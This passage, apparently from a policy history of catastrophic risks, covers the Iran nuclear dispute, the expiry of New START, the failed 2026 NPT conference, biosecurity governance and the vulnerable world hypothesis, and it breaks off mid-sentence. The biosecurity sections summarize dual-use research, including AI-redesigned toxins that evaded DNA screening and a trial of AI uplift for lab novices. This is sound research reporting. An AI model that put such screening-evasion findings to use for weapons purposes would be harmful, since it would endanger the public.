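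In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear program. It capped enrichment at 3.67% uranium-235, cut its stock of enriched uranium by about 98% and removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges. Inspectors gained daily access to enrichment sites, and Iran applied the Additional Protocol. American officials estimated that the limits lengthened the time Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year.

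Critics of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal objected that its main limits would lapse after ten or fifteen years and that it did not cover missiles. President Donald Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018 and restored sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed them about a year later. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 and started enriching uranium to 60% that April.

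Enriching uranium to 60% uranium-235 takes nearly all the enrichment effort needed for a bomb. Of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235. Ignoring losses, enriching to 60% means removing about 988 of the other atoms, and going on to 90% means removing only four more. Before the attacks of June 2025, the IAEA calculated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium at 60%, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. That contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs by the agency's figure of 25 kg per bomb.

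The agreement clearly constrained Iran while it lasted, since Iran kept to limits it later broke. Nobody can know whether Iran would have kept to them until they expired. The agency had a separate dispute with Iran over uranium traces at undeclared sites. Ynetnews reports that the agency has received no technically credible answer about them since 2019. The samples gave inspectors good reasons to question Iran, but Iran could still refuse to answer.

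### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. By November inspectors had returned to many of the sites the attacks had missed (IAEA, 2025). A second war began on 28 February 2026, and attacks hit nuclear facilities again.

That June, Iran and the United States signed a 14-point memorandum setting out agreements in principle to end the war, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said the deal required Iran to admit inspectors. But Iran insisted that the key sites would stay closed until a final agreement, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*.

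The IAEA's board was slow to report Iran to the Security Council. The agency's statute obliges the board to report breaches, but it put off doing so in June and September 2025 to give Iran more time, according to a statement published by the UK government (2026). It reported Iran on 9 September 2026, for the first time in 20 years. The vote was 23 to 3, with China and Russia against, according to the Washington Examiner's *IAEA reports Iran nuclear program to UN Security Council*. Both countries can veto any new penalty in the council.

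Inspectors now have almost no access to Iran's nuclear sites. Iran has not let them into the bombed sites since June 2025, and their only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station (Francois Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, Reuters, 19 November 2026). The International Atomic Energy Agency does not know what happened to Iran's highly enriched uranium and cannot rule out that Iran has diverted some of it.

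Iran has given several reasons for resisting nuclear inspections. The Jewish Press' *Debunking Iran’s Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), an editorial hostile to Tehran, lists the American withdrawal from the nuclear deal in 2018 and a claim that an enemy could use inspectors' information to choose targets. The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026) reports that on 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, also said the UN nuclear agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes.

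The NPT contains no such exception, and a government with something to hide would find these arguments useful. But the fear about targets is a serious problem for inspections everywhere, because countries will declare less if they think a declaration makes them easier to attack. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be working in June 2025, which set back Iran's production. They also ended the accounting that would have shown where its uranium was. Which effect matters more depends on how much of the uranium Iran can still reach.

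### How the American and Russian arsenals shrank

The United States and the Soviet Union together had more than 60,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s. The United States and Russia now have a little over 5,000 each, according to AP's *Nuclear Arms and Ending Wars in Iran and Ukraine Top the Agenda*. Treaties account for only part of this decline of more than 80%.

| Measure | Kind | What it cut or limited | Checks by the other side |
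|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | Treaty | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspections |
| START I, 1991 | Treaty | 6,000 warheads each on long-range missiles and bombers, by the treaty's counting rules | Inspections and data |
| Presidential initiatives, 1991–1992 | Parallel promises | Most short-range weapons | None |
| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | Treaty | 1,700 to 2,200 deployed long-range warheads each | None of its own |
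| American stockpile cuts, 2004–2009 | Unilateral | About half of the remaining American stockpile | None |
| New START, 2010 | Treaty | 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each | Inspections and data |

In September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw nearly all its short-range nuclear weapons from ships and bases abroad. He feared that the Soviet Union might break up and lose control of its nuclear weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev made similar promises eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin added to them in January. By one estimate, the two sides took at least 17,000 weapons out of service. A treaty might have taken years, but these promises did not provide for inspections, so nobody could confirm how many weapons Russia had destroyed. American officials later said Russia had not kept all its promises.

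None of the treaties in the table required either country to destroy a warhead. They limited missiles, bombers and deployed warheads, so each government decided whether to dismantle or store the others. Russia also had a financial reason to dismantle warheads, because from 1993 to 2013 it sold the United States fuel made from 500 tonnes of bomb-grade uranium, roughly the amount in 20,000 warheads.

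The end of the Cold War made all these cuts possible, and many would probably have happened without treaties. The treaties' more distinctive contribution was to give each side reliable information about forces it would otherwise have had to guess at. That contribution was also fragile, and the United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

### New START and its expiry

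New START took effect on 5 February 2011 and allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. A bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry, so the real number could be somewhat higher. The two countries exchanged data twice a year and notified each other when they moved or converted missiles and bombers. Each could make up to 18 inspections a year.

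At a missile base, inspectors chose one missile. The hosts opened its nose and covered the objects inside, so that the inspectors could count the warheads without seeing their design. Satellites had never been able to provide such a count. If the hosts said that a covered object was not nuclear, the inspectors could check it with a radiation detector.

Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed. The United States and Russia extended the treaty in 2021, using the only extension it allowed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, during its war in Ukraine, but said it would keep to the treaty's limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor.

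Russia had offered to respect New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same, but no agreement followed. In *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026), arms control podcast hosts Jeffrey Lewis and Aaron Stein mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. After those six months, a source told the Moscow newspaper Kommersant, in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), that the two governments were not in dialogue.

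Washington wants China included in any new agreement and sent Russia and China detailed proposals early in 2026, according to Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. China replies that it has far fewer weapons. AP puts its arsenal at a little over 600 warheads, but the Pentagon expects it to reach 1,000 by the end of the decade, according to Ozimek (2026) in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*. France has announced that it will enlarge its arsenal and stop disclosing the arsenal's size, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát*.

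The United States and Russia both have stored warheads that would fit on their existing missiles, so they could expand their deployed forces faster than either of these countries. Without inspections or data exchanges, each would find it harder to detect an expansion by the other and might prepare for the worst.

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen, China. Their declaration, printed in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), repeats that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but sets no limits and no date. The day before the meeting, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin’s nuclear moment* (2026) had argued that a commitment to begin talks, with clear orders to officials, would be a significant result. The declaration makes that commitment but gives officials no such orders. Putin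 said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

### Why the 2026 review conference failed

Members of the NPT normally meet every five years to review it, and they adopt a final document only if nobody objects. The 2015 conference failed because the United States opposed a proposed meeting on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia blocked the final document over references to the Ukrainian nuclear power station at Zaporizhzhia, which its troops had occupied.

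The NPT review conference failed for the third time in a row on 22 May 2026. The main obstacle was a line in the draft saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on keeping it, according to diplomats who spoke to Flatoff and Kimball for *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Iran rejected the line and also objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its inspected facilities. The conference president, the Vietnamese diplomat Do Hung Viet, saw there was no consensus and never put the text forward.

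By then the draft had already lost so much of its substance that even full agreement would have committed the nuclear powers to little. They had worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments, and the text had shrunk from 13 pages to eight. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists passages that were removed or weakened, including those on a successor to New START, on promises never to use nuclear weapons first and on keeping nuclear weapons under human control. The negotiators also dropped a reminder that extending the treaty indefinitely, as members did in 1995, did not entitle the five nuclear powers to keep their weapons indefinitely.

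### Is the system eroding?

Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that campaigns for limits on weapons, argues in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (2026) that the treaty is weakening. He points out that the American and Russian arsenals have no agreed limits for the first time since 1972. He also thinks none of the treaty's five recognized nuclear powers can credibly claim to be pursuing disarmament as the treaty requires. If they do not, other members may become less willing to accept inspections.

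Membership and restraint have nevertheless held up well. The NPT has 191 parties, and North Korea is the only country to have announced that it was leaving. Iran has remained a member through two wars. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, the same number as at the start of 1990, with North Korea in place of South Africa. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their soil. Only North Korea has openly tested a bomb since 1998, although the United States accuses China of a secret test in 2020. At the 2026 conference, most members resisted American attempts to remove support for the treaty banning all nuclear tests.

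Failed conferences are also poor predictors of the treaty's collapse. Several earlier ones, including those of 1980, 1990 and 2005, ended without an agreed document, and members did not leave as a result. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said in May that the treaty's legal obligations remain in force, but urged members to take three consecutive failures "very seriously".

Both sides can be right, because Kimball's evidence is stronger on the nuclear powers' obligations and the other side's is stronger on the spread of weapons. But membership is slow to reflect lost confidence in the treaty, because a government can spend years improving its technical abilities before it leaves. One country's decision can also change another's. Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said in 2018 that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, his country would follow as soon as possible.

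## 2001–2026: laboratories, gene synthesis and pandemics

Until the 1990s, the main biological danger came from state programmes such as the Soviet one. Since then, many ordinary laboratories have acquired the means to alter dangerous organisms, usually for good medical reasons.

In September and October 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at an army laboratory in Maryland and killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. In 2011 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores had come from. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense thinks the forensic methods have improved but the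 country is still not fully ready to identify the next attacker.

Congress tightened the rules for laboratories that held the most dangerous agents, requiring the laboratories to register and the FBI to vet their staff. It also paid for a large expansion of research on defence against these agents. The expansion gave more people access to them, although the attack had come from inside the defence programme, if the FBI was right about Ivins. In 2007 Congress's own auditors reported that no federal agency knew how many high-security laboratories the country had.

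Meanwhile the tools became cheaper. In 2002 researchers in New York State announced that they had made poliovirus from DNA ordered by post. In 2018 a Canadian team described rebuilding horsepox, a relative of smallpox, for about $100,000. Guarding the two official stocks of smallpox was therefore no longer enough to prevent others from obtaining the virus.

Cheap tools do not make everyone capable of an attack. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 13 people with nerve gas in Tokyo in 1995, had money and trained scientists, but its earlier attempt to spread anthrax made no one ill. There is still dispute over how much of the difficulty lies in materials and how much in skill, and the question has affected almost every policy since 2001.

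### Bird flu and the funding pause

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The natural virus rarely spread between people. Fewer than 600 people were known to have caught it, but almost 60% of them had died. Experiments that give an organism new or stronger abilities are called gain-of-function research.

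An American advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers promised to stop such work for 60 days, and the halt lasted a year. The board then looked at revised versions and recommended publishing both, though it split 12 to 6 over Fouchier's paper. Unlike the scientists at Asilomar, who had paused gene splicing before doing the experiments that worried them, the flu researchers paused after finishing theirs, when only publication could still be controlled.

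Fouchier and Kawaoka said that their results would help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses and prepare vaccines. Their critics thought the benefit was small and that an accident could do enormous harm. In 2014 Marc Lipsitch of Harvard and Thomas Inglesby of Johns Hopkins estimated the risk of a pandemic. They assumed a 0.2% chance per year that someone in a high-security laboratory would catch the virus there, and a 5 to 60% chance that the infection would spread widely. Together these give a risk of about 0.01 to 0.1% per laboratory per year. If ten laboratories did such work for twenty years, the chance of at least one pandemic would be 2 to 18%.

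Fouchier replied that his laboratory had far better precautions than the average laboratory, on which their accident rate was based, and he estimated a risk many orders of magnitude lower. Neither side had data on accidents in laboratories like his, so their estimates differed almost entirely because of their assumptions.

Accidents, rather than the argument over H5N1, led the government to act. In the summer of 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) admitted that dozens of its workers might have inhaled live anthrax and that it had sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. Staff at the NIH found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. That October the White House paused funding for gain-of-function work on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS.

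| Year | American measure | What it covered | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Dual-use research policy | Seven kinds of experiment with 15 agents | Replaced in 2024 |
| 2014 | Funding pause | Gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS | Ended in December 2017 |
| 2017 | Review by the health department | Projects likely to produce a more dangerous pandemic germ | Only a handful of reviews |
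| 2024 | Combined policy | More agents, and more kinds of pandemic research | Due to start on 6 May 2025 |
| 2025 | Executive order 14292 | "Dangerous" gain-of-function research | Signed on 5 May 2025, suspended the work and ordered new rules |
| 2026 | Policy on high-risk research | Any organism, judged by the likely result | Agencies to issue guidance |

The 2017 review covered few projects, mainly because it depended on the funding agencies to refer their own. All these measures worked through government funding, as the 1976 rules on gene splicing had.

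### The American rules of 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, the NIH gave researchers 13 days to report any work that met the executive order's definition, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*. The order also called for a permanent policy within 120 days, but the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) came out more than fourteen months after the order.

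The policy forbids federal money for research that is likely to make an organism more harmful, more contagious or harder to treat, or that recreates an extinct one, if the result could seriously damage society. It also forbids funding for biological research in "countries of concern". A project that might stray into the forbidden area can go ahead after the following review:

1. The researcher states in writing whether the work meets the definition.
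2. A committee of at least five experts at the university weighs the risks and benefits and agrees a safety plan with the researcher.
3. A single national body, independent of the researchers, advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days. It may also audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project carries no such risk.
4. If the work turns out to be dangerous after all, the researcher stops and reports it within 24 hours. Failing to do so can cost up to five years of federal funding.

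Earlier rules relied mainly on lists of organisms, as Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) explains. A definition by outcome, like the Biological Weapons Convention's, also covers organisms that nobody has thought to list. But someone has to judge each case, and here the grant applicant makes the first judgement. Boeing's employees had a similar conflict of interest when they certified their own company's aircraft, though the audits improve on that arrangement.

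Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has campaigned against the H5N1 experiments, welcomed the policy. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), he noted that most of its seven categories come from a 2004 report that officials had neglected. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the categories are so broad that they could stop work needed against future outbreaks. Its strategy chief told CIDRAP that the country should spend money on safer laboratories instead (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Even some supporters of tighter control fear that the wording will confuse people, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

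So far the suspension has had more practical effect than the policy. Work that the NIH has flagged stays paused until the agency issues its guidance and the national review body exists. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gives agencies 120 days to issue the guidance, or until 17 November 2026, but the policy itself allows 180, or until mid-January 2027. The policy does not bind laboratories without federal funding, and according to its text, closing that gap would need a new law. It also mostly does not cover designing organisms on a computer until someone proposes to make one.

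The older rules on gene splicing may also be dropped. In August 2026 NIH (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy that would cover all biological hazards and remove some of the paperwork for low-risk work.

### COVID-19 as a test

Experts had predicted a pandemic repeatedly and quite precisely. In September 2019 a board set up by the WHO and the World Bank warned of a fast-moving, lethal respiratory disease. The following month the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and Johns Hopkins University published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on their readiness. The United States ranked first, Britain second and New Zealand 35th.

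By the end of 2021 the United States had recorded more than 800,000 deaths from COVID-19 and New Zealand about 50. New Zealand is a remote island country with few people, so the comparison proves little by itself. A 2022 study of 177 countries in *The Lancet* adjusted for age and other factors and found that neither this index nor similar ones predicted infection or death rates. People's trust in their government and in one another were better predictors. If the link is causal, trust between people at least as high as Denmark's in every country would have meant about 40% fewer infections.

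Some of the index's developers replied in 2023 that countries with good laboratories count more of their dead and tend to have older populations. When they used estimates of excess deaths and adjusted for age, higher scores were associated with lower mortality, although the United States still did much worse than its score implied. Both results can be true, because the index measured what a country possessed, such as laboratories and stockpiles, and governments varied greatly in how they used it. The index could not measure whether leaders would act on advice or the public would cooperate with them.

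Scientists responded to the pandemic faster than most governments did. Chinese researchers published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Britain began vaccinating the public that December. In one widely cited model, vaccines averted almost 20 million deaths in their first year, most of them in richer countries that had bought up the early supply. There is no better recent example of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument that new technology can bring safety. But the WHO estimates that there were still about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. An independent panel called February 2020 a lost month because most governments waited to see what would happen after the WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January.

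Nobody has established where the virus that causes Covid-19 came from. In June 2025 an advisory group to the WHO reported that most of the available evidence suggested it had spread to humans from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. The group could not rule out a laboratory accident, because China had not shared the genetic sequences of hundreds of early patients' viruses or enough information about the work and safety of laboratories in Wuhan. In January 2025 the CIA had judged a laboratory origin more likely, but with low confidence.

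The WHO has no power to send investigators into a country that refuses them. Meselson's team had to wait 13 years, until after the Soviet Union collapsed, to investigate the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Evidence from Wuhan's markets and hospitals will become harder to recover with each year. Regulators do not have to know how Covid-19 began before they act, however, because most known pandemics came from animals and laboratory infections have certainly killed people, as one did in Birmingham in 1978.

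### The Pandemic Agreement

The WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025 but left its hardest part, a system for sharing pathogens and the products made from them, to an annex. Countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until they finish the annex, and they missed their first deadline in May 2026, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026).

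The same dispute arose in 2007, when Indonesia stopped sending H5N1 influenza samples to the WHO after an Australian company used one to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might not have been able to afford. WHO members settled it in 2011, but only for influenza. Under the new pandemic agreement, participating manufacturers would offer the WHO 20% of their production of relevant vaccines, drugs and tests during a pandemic, at least half of it free. Negotiators have not yet defined which manufacturers will take part or on what terms.

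African governments insist that access to pathogens and the sharing of benefits begin together. They have proposed that samples and data stay with the country or region that found them. Before using them, a manufacturer would have to accept that country's conditions and sign a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). Companies can often get a genetic sequence elsewhere, which weakens the bargaining position of the country that reports an outbreak. Pakistan's delegate answered that finding a sequence somewhere is not the same as lawful and traceable access, and that countries will share quickly when they can see what they will get in return. Contracts also take time, and a delay of weeks during an outbreak could lead to many deaths.

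A two-week round of negotiations ended on 13 November 2026 without agreement. Diplomats reported significant progress and planned three more rounds between January and March, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives the new target as May 2027. Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026) reports that in September negotiators were still discussing which germs count as having pandemic potential and which laboratories and databases would take part.

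Members had more success amending the existing International Health Regulations. The amendments they agreed in 2024 created a formal "pandemic emergency" and took effect for most countries in September 2025. The governance lag for these modest changes was five years and eight months from the emergency declaration of January 2020. The larger agreement has not yet taken effect. The United States rejected the amendments and left the WHO in January 2026.

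### Who checks orders for synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order can check a request before the material exists, which laboratory inspectors cannot do. They can compare the sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and confirm that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Several large suppliers formed a consortium in 2009 and agreed to do both. Others do not, and so avoid the cost of these checks.

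In 2024 the Biden administration told researchers with federal grants to buy only from suppliers that screen. Suppliers had to screen to sell to this large group of customers, but they could still sell to private buyers without screening. Britain issued voluntary guidance the same year, and the European Commission proposed legal duties for suppliers in December 2025. Governments have not yet agreed to clarify existing treaties in a way that would oblige companies everywhere to screen.

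Screening has gaps even at companies that practise it. With the FBI's approval, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. In a 2025 study led by Microsoft, scientists used AI to redesign known toxins on a computer so that they no longer resembled the originals, and found that screening software missed many of them. They told the software's makers before publishing, and an update then caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work, which mostly fixed the flaw before anyone exploited it.

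Regulators are trying to keep up. From 13 October 2026, the American standard was due to require suppliers to detect sequences whose function makes them dangerous, even if they resemble nothing on a list. Eleven days before that date, the government had not issued its promised guidance, according to *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026). The 2025 executive order had asked for revised screening rules within 90 days. New American rules on ordering DNA arrived that autumn, and Homeland Security Newswire lists a *Science* report that biosecurity experts gave them tempered praise.

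### Mirror life

Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life on Earth uses only one form of each, with left-handed proteins and right-handed DNA. Biologists can already make some mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. There is no bacterium made entirely of them.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might have little defence against a mirror bacterium. The viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it. The group thought that building one would take at least a decade and a great deal of money. Some of the signatories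 had been working towards mirror cells, and Kate Adamala, of the University of Minnesota, gave up her project.

The signatories asked funders not to support the creation of mirror bacteria, but did not seek to restrict research on individual mirror molecules. Sceptics doubted that mirror bacteria would find enough nutrients among ordinary molecules, and feared that warnings of catastrophe would discourage funding for useful chemistry. The signatories had considered the first objection and replied that some common nutrients have no handedness, so mirror bacteria could use them.

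The American policy of July 2026 forbids the creation of mirror organisms in federally funded research. It came only 19 months after the warning and well before the danger, though it covers just one country. Restraint has been easy because no industry depends on mirror bacteria, no army is known to want them, and they are far beyond the means of a small group. Researchers also cannot run tests like those that led the NIH to relax its gene-splicing rules, because they would first have to make a mirror bacterium.

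### Does AI help novices in the laboratory?

If skill is the main obstacle to misuse, an AI system that can teach it would matter more than cheap DNA. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported the first large randomised trial of whether AI can help novices with laboratory work. They divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups, one with access to AI chatbots and the internet, and the other with access to the internet only. Over several weeks, both groups attempted laboratory tasks related to work with viruses, using harmless materials.

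Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 others (6.6%). This result shows no sign of a benefit but cannot exclude one. If AI had doubled the true success rate, a trial of this size would have had only about a one-in-four chance of producing a statistically significant difference. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five separate tasks. The researchers' combined estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from a moderate hindrance to more than a doubling.

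The chatbots dated from mid-2025, and nobody has published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. SecureBio and RAND analysed the participants' conversations and found that the chatbots often gave wrong advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire. Some novices failed because of bad answers, not just lack of practice, so it is riskier to extend the reassuring result to later models, which may give better ones. The trial also did not test whether AI helps people with laboratory training, who are fewer but start much closer to success.

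### The biological weapons talks since 2022

In December 2022 members of the BWC set up a working group to strengthen the convention, putting verification back on the agenda for the first time since 2001. They gave the group seven subjects, from scientific developments to compliance, and 60 days of meetings over four years.

Two of the proposals would create new permanent bodies, one to advise members on advances in science and the other to channel help to countries that want to build up peaceful biology and defences against disease. They form a package because poorer countries care most about the second. Technology sharing and export controls, which divided negotiators in 2001, are still deeply contested, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

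CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026) reports that members disagree about whether every verification measure must be legally binding or whether some voluntary ones would be worth having. Insisting on binding measures can block any step until governments agree on all of them, even though it sounds more ambitious. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system, but he did not explain how it would work.

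The group decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision. On the last evening of its December 2024 session, a single country undid the year's progress, according to an article on Longterm Wiki. A year later the group again failed to adopt its report (CBW Events, *Closure of WG7, some reflections*, 2025). If each of about 190 members had an independent 1% chance of objecting to a text, the chance that none would object would be 0.99¹⁹⁰, or about 15%. The ozone treaty avoids this problem by allowing a two-thirds vote on faster cuts. But governments are less willing to be outvoted on weapons than on refrigerants, as the Soviet Union made clear in 1946. A rule that the most capable states reject would also not cover the laboratories that matter most.

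Members have nevertheless come closer to agreement than at any time since 2001. In February 2026 they had agreed, or nearly agreed, on 75% of the text. By the end of August the figure was 93.5%, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), though the remaining passages were the ones members had put off. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without a deal the process risked "imploding". Some delegates were already wondering privately whether to move the effort to the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons. That would avoid the argument about sharing technology.

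The last five days of talks run from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to the United Nations' *Working Group on the strengthening of the Biological Weapons Convention, 10th session*. A 2027 review conference, which also works by consensus, will still have to approve anything the group agrees.

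## 2003–2026: the argument extended to all technology, and its critics

The biological weapons talks concern one family of weapons, but since the 1990s several scientists and philosophers have argued that the danger comes from technological progress in general. If they are right, a treaty against one weapon does nothing about any danger from the next discovery.

According to EA Forum's *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Bertrand Russell gave an early version of this idea in a speech to the House of Lords in 1945, ten years before the Russell–Einstein Manifesto. In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann, who had helped design the Nagasaki bomb, applied it to technology as a whole. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes him at length. Von Neumann thought useful and harmful techniques lay too close together for anyone to separate "the lions from the lambs".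 He expected no general remedy and put his hope in a long series of small, sensible decisions.

### From Sagan to Tegmark

The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994) that humans had "become powerful without becoming commensurately wise". He imagined that some civilizations elsewhere set limits on themselves and get through a "time of perils", while others perish. One of his examples was a rocket meant to protect the earth by pushing an asteroid off a collision course, which could also push a harmless one onto it. Because large impacts are so rare, Sagan thought misuse was the greater danger for the time being. He wanted astronomers to find and track asteroids first, and engineers to wait to build the deflection system until it was needed.

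Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, worried more about who would have the power. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000) he argued that nuclear weapons required rare materials and large factories, whereas genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) might require only knowledge. He added that their products might copy themselves, so a single release could do unlimited damage. Joy proposed giving up some kinds of research and cited the American renunciation of biological weapons as a precedent. The precedent was weak, because the United States gave up weapons its generals hardly wanted, while Joy was asking companies to give up products they hoped to sell. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid replied that he had projected the technology forwards and left out the courts, regulators and customers who would react to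 it. Twenty-six years later, the self-copying molecular machines he feared do not exist.

Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, estimated in *Our Final Century* (2003) that civilization had no better than an even chance of reaching 2100 without a serious setback, by which he meant something well short of extinction. He also bet that a biological attack or accident would cause a million casualties by the end of 2020, and the psychologist Steven Pinker later took the other side. Covid-19 killed more than a million people in 2020, so the outcome of the bet depends on whether the virus came from a laboratory, which nobody has established.

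Tegmark thought the problem had become urgent because people could no longer rely on learning caution after inventing a technology. In the past, they had time to develop fire extinguishers after fire and seat belts after cars. With nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and a future strong AI, he argued, people need to get things right the first time because they may not have a second chance.

The nuclear record supports Tegmark only in part. Officers and engineers learned from false alarms that harmed nobody, so a society can learn something about a disaster without suffering it. But they learned incompletely, since test data was mistaken for a real attack in 1962 and again in 1979. People also have a moment to stop after an alarm, but not once a virus is spreading from person to person. Tegmark cited millions of dollars in new funding for research on safe AI as evidence that wisdom was gaining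 ground, but the funding shows effort, not that anyone had become safer.

### The urn of inventions

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, turned these worries into a precise claim in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

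To show how much luck mattered, he changes one fact of physics. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to require kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Suppose it had required only a battery, some metal and some glass. Bostrom imagines events like these:

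1. Szilard tries to keep his discovery secret, but he can persuade other physicists not to publish only by telling them why.
2. The American government bans nuclear physics. The physicists it dismisses guess the reason, and scientists abroad make the discovery for themselves.
3. After bombs destroy several cities, governments confiscate glass, batteries and magnets, and police raid private homes.
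4. Some people have already hidden the materials. Attacks continue, for motives ranging from hatred and extortion to curiosity, and survivors abandon the cities.

Nuclear bombs are out of private hands mainly because the material is hard to make, a barrier that nobody planned. Energy was never the obstacle. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) calculates that the energy of a one-kiloton explosion would cost about $50,000 to buy as electricity. One type of American hydrogen bomb cost only about $8,000 per kiloton in today's money.

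The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely". It allows one exception, which is that the world may first move far enough out of what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

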